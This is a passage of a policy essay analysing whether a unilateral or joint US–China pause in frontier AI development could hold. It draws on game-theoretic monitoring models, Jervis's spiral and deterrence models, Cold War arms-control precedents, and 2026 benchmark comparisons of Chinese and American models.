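The window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and so takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed.

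| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, when China could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If restarting development took one month, the agreement would end at month 14.8 instead of 18.9. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding compute would keep the window from shrinking.

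A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but Gan's formulas imply that it would last only about five months.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The standard of deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a breakout would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which is far above the ceiling.

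The payoffs are also based on a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80% in the paper's model of AI development. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

### Whether being overtaken would be decisive

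Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. That might be true if the rival could immediately use a temporary advantage, for example in a cyberattack. But if the contest is to reach the final level of capability first, the follower's breakout fails in the main example. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. The leader then restarts with much more compute, while the follower no longer has anyone to copy, and the leader reaches the final level first, in month 39.6.

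This result also depends on the follower being weak at research. If China could do its own research at half the American speed, the United States would find it harder to retake the lead. Parrack expects an American compute advantage to help the United States recover lost ground, and notes that it could run about nine times as much AI as China even if their models were equally capable. With that advantage, being overtaken for a time need not be decisive.

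### How much safety a pause would buy

Gan also estimates the probability that either country causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The estimate starts from a 75% risk if the leader develops AI at full speed, a figure that the AI Futures Project offered only as an example. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country completes its development or lasts until both have finished. It could end at the earlier point if, for example, the first country could then protect everyone from the other's AI.

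| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first country to finish can end the danger, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 29% from an American pause alone. In this case, Chinese reciprocation helps mainly by making a longer pause possible. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, an American pause alone achieves little, because China eventually develops the same technology with less safety research. Even without slowing down, China could cut the risk after an American pause from 94% to 62% by doubling its rate of safety progress to match the normal American rate.

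The benefit also depends on what American companies do with the time. The risk is 29% if they move their capability-research compute into safety, but 71% if they use all their compute to serve customers for those 12 months, which is close to the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a temporary pause.

Slowing down late can be worse than racing. In one of Gan's simulations, the United States limits its own risk each month, which delays it most when its models are very powerful. China gets close while the danger is greatest, and the combined risk rises from 80% to 97%, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, when AI can help with safety research.

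How long a slowdown needs to be is disputed. Amodei hopes for an "extra year or two", which is at least as long as the twelve-month catch-up time. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Milder measures would use up much less of the lead. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The United States could probably stay ahead despite that delay, without Chinese cooperation, if its lead is six months, but perhaps not if its lead is three months and China relies little on diffusion.

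## The spiral model and the deterrence model applied to an American slowdown

In Gan's model, the follower does not react when the leader pauses. Chinese leaders probably would react, and their reaction would depend partly on why they thought the Americans had paused. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two theories of how rivals interpret concessions, which imply opposite policies.

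The spiral model starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. AI has similar double uses, since a model that finds flaws in American software for engineers to fix can also find flaws in Chinese software.

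According to the spiral model, fear drives both rivals. One threatens or punishes the other, expecting it to back down. The other becomes frightened or angry and arms itself instead, so the first decides it was too mild and threatens again. Concessions can stop this process by reducing that fear.

According to the deterrence model, the rival wants to gain and is not especially afraid, so it takes a concession as a sign of weakness and demands more. An MIT course memo, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017), adds that when the other state finally decides to stand firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings and may go far enough to start a war.

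Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, lists what the deterrence model assumes about the rival:

- It is highly expansionist.
- It has few interests in common with the defender.
- It knows that the defender only wants to keep what it has.
- It interprets concessions as weakness.
- It expects a state that gives way on one issue to give way on others.

The assumption that the rival knows the defender is satisfied is doubtful for AI. Chinese leaders have heard Trump talk about winning, and they face American chip controls. If they think the United States is seeking dominance, they may suspect that a pause is a trick.

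### A one-year American pause under each model

Suppose American companies have a six-month lead and the US government forbids them to train more capable models for twelve months, asking for nothing in return.

If the spiral model is right, Chinese leaders have been building up AI mainly because they fear what the United States would do with a commanding lead. But Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state willing to match genuine concessions would probably suspect that a friendly gesture was meant to make it lower its guard. China would therefore change nothing for the first few months and watch whether American companies release stronger models or keep adding chips. If they do neither, Chinese officials who wanted a crash programme would lose their best argument. Beijing might then postpone a large training run or offer to discuss inspections, and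 the United States could respond by extending the pause.

This could take most of the year, and Chinese models would be catching up in the meantime. American officials who expected a quick answer might give up just before one came.

If the deterrence model is right, Chinese leaders conclude that the United States lacks resolve, and they tell their laboratories to speed up. They may also demand concessions for joining the pause, such as an end to chip controls, and demand more if Washington agrees. By the eighth month, Chinese models are close to the frontier, and American officials threaten to restart development and cut off all chip sales. Chinese leaders ignore the threat because they remember that the same officials paused without asking for anything in return. The United States then carries out the threat, causing a crisis that neither country expected.

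Jervis thought great powers ran more of this risk than small ones, because others see a great power's retreat as an invitation to take advantage. The MIT memo gives four conditions under which concessions are more dangerous: the rival is an aggressor and knows it, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong, and its gains help it take more. China is strong, and gains in AI build on each other because a better model can help develop the next one. But a pause adopted for American safety reasons would not be a response to a Chinese demand, so it would set less of a precedent than lifting chip controls at Beijing's request. The two sides of the American debate disagree about whether China is an aggressor.

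China may also be developing AI mainly for domestic economic growth. In that case, an American pause would neither reassure its leaders nor tempt them to exploit it, and they would carry on much as before.

### Whether AI favours attack, and whether outsiders could tell

Jervis's 1978 article argues that the severity of the security dilemma varies between periods, depending partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. That depends on both cost (whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attack) and timing (whether striking first brings an advantage). European leaders before the First World War believed that attack had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence, but by then the belief had encouraged those leaders to arm heavily and hurry into war.

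Experts disagree about how much military advantage AI could give a state. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could help to design biological weapons, locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even one that used superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly.

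Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as who is right. Bessent's warning about a Chinese victory reflects a belief that whoever moves first gains an enormous advantage. Chinese leaders who shared that belief would have reason to fear an American lead even if they had no wish to expand, and would also be afraid to pause.

The security dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, for example by building forts, which cannot move. Jervis's example closest to AI is research on hunting submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles protect a country by guaranteeing that it can retaliate, so a state could reassure its rival by giving up research on how to find them. However, the state needs some of that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe.

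AI safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research. To learn whether a model can break into computer networks, safety researchers have to develop good ways of getting it to try. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product. Both kinds of research use the same chips and buildings, and often the same people. A satellite picture of a data centre can't show which kind is going on inside.

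This is a serious problem for the kind of pause that reduced risk most in Gan's estimates, in which companies move their compute into safety research. The data centres would look as busy as before to Chinese observers. Switching off the data centres would be more convincing but would leave less compute for safety research.

Jervis argues that the danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive from defensive preparations. Even a state satisfied with the status quo then has to behave like an aggressor. If defence has the advantage, the danger is smaller, and states can learn something about a rival's intentions from how much it arms, though little from the kind of weapons it chooses. In AI, the equivalent of how much a state arms would be its total compute, so Beijing would learn more about American intentions from a cap on compute than from a promise to do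 only safety research.

Montgomery (2006) is less optimistic, arguing in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Since outsiders can't easily tell offensive from defensive AI, he would expect that any American step large enough to convince Beijing would also be risky for the United States.

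### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a leading model of how such signals create trust. In his model, some states prefer to cooperate if the other side does too, while others would rather take advantage, and no state can tell which kind it is facing. A risky concession builds trust if trustworthy states are more willing to take the risk than untrustworthy ones.

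Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that the United States wants safety and a 60% chance that it wants dominance. Either kind of American government would readily give a speech about restraint, so a speech leaves the estimate at 40%. Now suppose the United States makes a concession that a safety-seeking government would make 80% of the time and a dominance-seeking one 20% of the time. The estimate rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. A second, independent concession of the same kind would raise it to 91%.

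If Chinese leaders expected the United States to keep its side of a joint pause only if it was seeking safety, one such concession would take them past the one-half threshold in the ordinary stag hunt. They would need two to pass the seven-eighths threshold that applies if pausing alone would be a catastrophe for China.

A pause announced from a secure lead, with chip controls still in place, would reveal little about American aims. A government that wanted dominance could also pause without risking its lead, and might even want to if it feared losing control of its own models. Chinese leaders might conclude that the Americans take that danger seriously, and perhaps take it more seriously themselves. If Washington tightened chip controls at the same time, they could reasonably suspect it of trying to preserve its lead.

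The United States would send a stronger signal by letting its lead shrink or selling China more chips, because a government bent on dominance would hate to do either. But these would also be the worst concessions to make to an ambitious China, and the United States could not take the chips back.

Inspections offer a better trade-off. If the United States let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, it would find it very hard to hide a secret project. If it had really stopped, it would risk exposing some of its technical secrets, but it would have no secret project to lose. Jervis also recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The one-year pause could become four three-month pauses, with each one after the first conditional on what China had done so far.

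A secure lead makes restraint less risky, though it also weakens the signal. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor revealed itself, but Austria had powerful neighbours and could not. The United States is closer to Britain's position if its lead is large. China is closer to Austria's because it is behind and has fewer chips, so it may need more reassurance before it takes a risk.

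Scholars disagree about how often states can credibly signal peaceful intentions. Some think states must always assume the worst about each other, while others think peaceful states can always find a signal costly enough to be believed but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note that little empirical work exists on the question. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, where the stakes are far lower than in a contest between nuclear powers.

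### Fear, ambition or both

The strongest argument for the spiral model is that China would have reason to be afraid even if it had no ambitions abroad. If superintelligence could disable its nuclear deterrent, no Chinese government could safely ignore an American lead. American officials may overlook this because they know their own intentions. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who agreed in 1949 that only countries planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are dropping AI safeguards because they fear a rival will dominate, and that this makes all of them less safe.

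But a frightened China might still refuse to slow down. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides want only to be safe, but no available arrangement can make both feel safe. If the American and Chinese governments each feel secure only when their own AI is better, a joint pause will leave at least one of them feeling insecure.

The case for the deterrence model rests on the harm that can come from trusting the wrong rival. Jervis warns that people who are very conscious of the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender. Many in Britain thought the First World War had been avoidable, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler had only limited grievances. If a lead in AI can become permanent, the United States might have no chance to correct a similar mistake.

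Glaser argues that neither model covers states that are both insecure and greedy. A concession makes such a state less afraid but may also encourage its ambitions, and pressure can do the opposite. He notes that the right policy towards it can be the same as towards a rival whose motives are unknown. For the United States, that might mean a pause that made it less threatening but left it able to restart quickly. Chip controls complicate such a policy because they protect the American ability to recover but are also something China has reason to fear.

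A 2018 essay in The American Interest describes a related danger, in which a rising power becomes ambitious and then starts to fear decline. This could make the end of a pause more dangerous than its beginning. Chinese models might catch up during the pause, leading Chinese leaders to expect victory, and the United States might then restart with more compute and pull ahead again.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

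Jervis cautions that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state is acting out of fear or ambition, because both can lead to the same hostile acts. The table lists observations that would favour one model over the other.

| Observation | Favours the spiral model | Favours the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to earlier American concessions | China offers something comparable, perhaps after a delay | China accepts them and asks for more |
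| Response to earlier American pressure | China becomes more hostile and works harder to catch up | China backs down or offers a compromise |
| Aims | China wants protection and would accept parity | China keeps pushing for primacy even when it is secure |
| Chances to gain at low risk | China leaves them alone unless its safety is at stake | China takes them |
| Internal debate | Officials cite American threats, and advocates of restraint gain influence when the United States holds back | Officials cite American weakness as an opportunity |
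| Attitude to inspection | China accepts checks that bind both sides | China wants American promises but avoids checks on itself |

Some Chinese behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models can explain it. China might refuse inspections because it planned to cheat or because it feared spies. If it built its own chips in response to American controls, it could be protecting itself or trying to win. Building many data centres would fit both models, and would also fit a China interested mainly in economic growth.

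Internal debate could be the most revealing evidence, but it is the hardest to obtain. Glaser points out that a concession can work without changing any leader's mind, by shifting power from one domestic faction to another. An American pause might, for example, strengthen Chinese regulators against officials who want faster development. Outsiders can read published speeches and articles, but they don't have access to the private discussions in which Chinese leaders explain their reasons to each other.

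Even private records may not show whether a conflict arose from a security dilemma. Scholars still disagree about whether the First World War did. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls with some astonishment that Jervis himself concluded that the Cold War did not.

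## Past cases in which one rival held back first

The spiral and deterrence models predict opposite responses from a rival when a state holds back. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders several times gave up a weapon, or stopped testing one, before the other side had agreed to do the same. The other side reciprocated in some cases but not in others.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests

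On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. A single Soviet test would have released him from this promise. He also gave up little by making it, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had set off a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, and both could go on testing underground.

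The Soviet Union responded to Kennedy's speech within days. It broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let the controlled press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Five days after the speech, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Another five days later, the two governments agreed on a crisis hotline. On July 25, they and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

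Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, because they scatter radioactive debris over thousands of miles. Underground tests are harder to detect, and negotiators left them out of the treaty so that neither side would have to admit inspectors. Both countries then moved their testing underground. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, considers that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

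Khrushchev needed little persuading to end nuclear tests. In late 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end them "once and for all", in a letter reproduced in American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Wang (2020) argues that American officials had a further motive, since they hoped to use the split between Moscow and Beijing to hold back China's nuclear programme. Kennedy's pledge may therefore have given Khrushchev a good moment to act without changing his mind about much. It did improve the mood, and Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

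### The withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also stop carrying short-range nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal times. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded eight days later by promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of short-range missiles, among other steps listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

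Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes both sides' promises as only politically binding and impossible to verify. The lack of verification mattered less than it might have, because a hidden stock of nuclear artillery shells could not have upset a balance that rested on thousands of long-range missiles.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments worried about who would end up controlling the weapons scattered across its republics. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many American weapons in Europe no longer had a sensible target. Bush was also taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), so he had good reason to expect a positive answer.

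### Gorbachev's test moratorium, which Washington refused to join

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, eventually to January 1, 1987. The United States kept testing throughout. A State Department spokesman said in August 1986 that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

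The White House said in a December 1985 statement that better verification must come first, and it had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test (Reagan Library, 1985). But Time reported that two weeks before that statement, Gorbachev had written to President Ronald Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the testing halt. Verification was therefore not the only obstacle. Joining would also have stopped work on Reagan's planned missile defence system, according to the Nuclear Museum.

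Western officials also doubted that the Soviet Union had given up much. NATO specialists believed it had finished the tests it needed for two new missiles before it stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. In August 1986, American government analysts judged that Gorbachev was mainly appealing to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States, and that he might be under pressure at home to resume testing (Reagan Library, 1986). That December, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed resuming after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). Both countries tested in February 1987.

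Gorbachev had stopped testing for about eighteen months, and the United States had not stopped in return. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* records that he stopped again in October 1991 and that the United States began a moratorium in 1992. The Soviet offer had hardly changed, but by then the Cold War was over and Washington had much less use for new warheads. In 1985 the American government behaved much as Bessent says China would, continuing to test regardless of what its rival did.

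### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). In November 1969 Nixon gave up the American weapons without asking for anything in return. He told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, kept only defensive research and backed a British draft treaty. Wright argues that Nixon gave up the weapons with the least military use and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

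In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons and proposed its own draft, according to the Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build a much larger secret programme, partly inside an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

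Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Jervis expects friendly gestures to meet this kind of suspicion. Even so, the Soviet Union did not gain a decisive advantage. The United States could do without the weapons Nixon had given up as long as it had nuclear ones, so it could tolerate being deceived. An American pause in AI would risk much more if a lead in AI mattered as much as Bessent thinks.

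### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union declared that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. The moratorium began about seven months later, after what CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "many hurried tests". AI companies that expected a pause would have a similar reason to hurry their largest training runs.

The three countries kept to the moratorium for almost three years without inspections while they tried to negotiate a permanent ban. When Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing because they thought the halt was delaying weapons development, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. That summer the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had begun testing the year before.

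The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, as the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* recounts. The United States at first tested only underground and did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had carried out dozens of atmospheric tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Each side could detect a large test almost at once but could not detect the preparations for one, so the Soviet Union gained a head start by preparing its tests during the moratorium.

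### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In a more recent case, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on September 25, 2015, that neither the US nor the Chinese government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The United States gave up little, since it already denied doing this. The agreement is therefore better evidence of how China responds to US demands than to US restraint.

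Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that the American security company's analysts believed were working from China or for it. Of these break-ins, 182 were at American organisations. The monthly count of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives thought China was keeping its promise, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

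But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye attributes it to several causes, including American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Private companies had also exposed Chinese operations in detail. Xi, for his part, was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes. China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016) reports that American officials gave the criminal charges much of the credit. If they were right, the episode supports the deterrence model, because China backed down under pressure.

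The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, said he thought the hackers had moved from collecting everything they could to more precise theft, which is harder to notice. FireEye could see only part of the activity, mostly through its own customers. One group stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, while another used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States throughout. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

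Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging Chinese AI. If Chinese companies released fewer models during an American pause, they might be slowing down or keeping their best models to themselves.

### Graduated steps and the evidence on reciprocity

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for making concessions called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A state announces that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a small concession that it has described in advance. It keeps going for a while even if the rival doesn't respond, whereas under tit-for-tat it would stop after one refusal. If the rival responds in kind, the state takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival does something hostile, the state retaliates just enough to show that it is not weak. Russia Matters treats Kennedy in 1963 and Bush in 1991 as successful examples.

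In a laboratory test of GRIT, Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Their supposed human opponent actually followed one of four fixed strategies, which included GRIT, silent tit-for-tat and a competitive strategy with deceitful announcements. GRIT drew the most cooperation. However, a player who was cheated in one round could make up for it in later rounds, and always knew what the opponent had just done. States in an AI race might have neither advantage. Gorbachev's moratorium also had most of the features of GRIT, including patience, but did not lead the United States to halt.

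Evidence from real diplomacy is broader but less specific. *Three-Way Street*, a 1990 study by the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, examined about forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It used records of thousands of events, each scored by how friendly or hostile it was, and found that one country's behaviour helped to predict another's later behaviour, although each country also tended to continue what it was already doing. The three relationships were also uneven, so China's response to the United States did not simply mirror the American response to China.

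If governments run largely on routine, they are more likely to reciprocate a long slowdown than a brief one, which they could easily ignore, though a long slowdown also uses up more of the US lead. However, the study covers everything from trade visits to threats, and a country that answers one friendly statement with another may not halt its most important technology programme in return for a US slowdown.

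### Why rivals so seldom agree to limits

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the failures to monitoring. In their model, one state could secretly arm, and another tries to find out whether it is doing so. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded. Success would gain the cheater *g*, the programme costs *k*, and *S* is the value that the deal creates and that the cheater could lose. Leaving out the small discount for future gains, the deal can deter cheating if:

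(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*g* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 20, *g* is 100 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, a 39% chance of detection is enough. If its chance of succeeding is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. A technology that a state can develop quickly in secret therefore requires far better monitoring.

Inspectors can improve monitoring, but they may also learn enough to help their own side win a war or an arms race, which would leave the state that let them in worse off. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to expose cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected state. The upper limit on monitoring here comes from the secrets it exposes, rather than from its cost as in Gan's model. Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, some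 deal is always available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their historical evidence fits this explanation. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have told whether a factory had switched, but Britain refused to admit any. Its naval minister feared they would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few supplies the British forces had. Likewise, Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein thought the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

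Better inspection methods can reduce how much a country must reveal to show that it is complying. In the 1980s American negotiators first wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept the same access to American sites. They settled on narrower inspections and a sensor at one missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. This led to the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles.

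### Conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

In two of the five Cold War cases, the rival responded with lasting restraint of its own. Even if the five cases were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They were not chosen at random, and the sample is probably biased. Leaders tend to make concessions when they expect a good response, which makes success look more common than it would be for an American pause that took Beijing by surprise. Mutual restraint that both sides kept quiet may have left no record, which would make success look less common than it was.

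| First step | Could the rival check without inspectors? | How much did the rival still need what it was to give up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Yes | Little, as it could test underground | Matched |
| Bush, 1991 | No | Little | Matched, though nobody could confirm how fully |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | Only partly | A lot, for missile defence | Refused |
| Nixon, 1969 | No | A lot, to judge by its secret programme | Matched in public, violated in secret |
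| Soviet Union, 1958 | Yes for large tests, no for small underground ones | A lot, to judge by pressure to resume on both sides | Matched, then collapsed |

The successes differ from the failures in how much the rival still needed what it would have to give up, although for Nixon's case and the 1958 moratorium the judgement of that need relies partly on how things turned out. Ease of checking doesn't distinguish them, since the 1991 withdrawals succeeded without any verification.

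By this standard, frontier AI looks like a hard case, because both governments expect large economic and military gains from it and neither has an obvious substitute. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests was easy to match partly because both sides could keep testing underground. A pause limited to the largest training runs might be somewhat similar for China, which could keep putting existing models to use in its economy. Such a pause would be less attractive if Chinese leaders thought they needed stronger models to compete. Fear of a technology can also reduce a rival's interest in it, as fear of radioactive fallout did to some extent with atmospheric testing, so Chinese views of AI's dangers matter too.

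In both successes, the rival had also already shown signs that it was willing. Khrushchev had written his letter, and Gorbachev had made his proposals years before Bush acted. The nearest equivalent in AI is the 2024 statement by President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement limits one use of AI but not its development.

AI is partly like battleships and partly like aircraft. Large data centres are hard to hide, so an agreement to limit the total number of chips might need few inspections, but a limit on what the chips compute would need many more. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI meets both conditions. Inspectors in an American data centre might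 learn how to train a better model, and inspectors in a Chinese one might learn about surveillance or military work that the state wants to hide. A device similar to the missile-factory sensor would ease this problem if it revealed only how much computing the chips did and engineers could make it hard to fool.

Political upheaval helped in some cases. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible. That fits Gorbachev's later years well, but China has not had a new leader since Xi took power in 2012. Tension between the United States and China need not rule out an agreement, though, because a wider set of cases discussed in War on the Rocks includes deals that rivals made when relations were bad.

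A state that has held back must also be ready to stop holding back if its rival cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington hates to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have abandoned them. The United States did keep to its renunciation of biological weapons while the Soviet programme grew. But in 1961 it needed only two weeks to resume nuclear testing, because nobody could mistake the Soviet explosions for anything else. Evidence of a secret training run would be much less clear, and American officials might lose months of their lead arguing over whether China had broken its word.

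## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates published during 2026 put the best Chinese models from two or three months to about eight months behind the best American ones, and some comparisons of test scores make the two countries look almost level.

### Composite indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on several benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, into one number. American companies built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed these leaders by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones on average. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, though this comparison is not strictly between countries.

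The same gap can look longer when converted from points to months. Open-weight models were eight points behind, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gain would normally take about seven months. Part of the difference may arise because companies release models several weeks or months apart, so the frontier advances in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the lag depends on whether an analyst dates a Chinese model by the American model just below it, the one just above it, or a smooth trend line.

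Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a similar index. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on it, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 ranked third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

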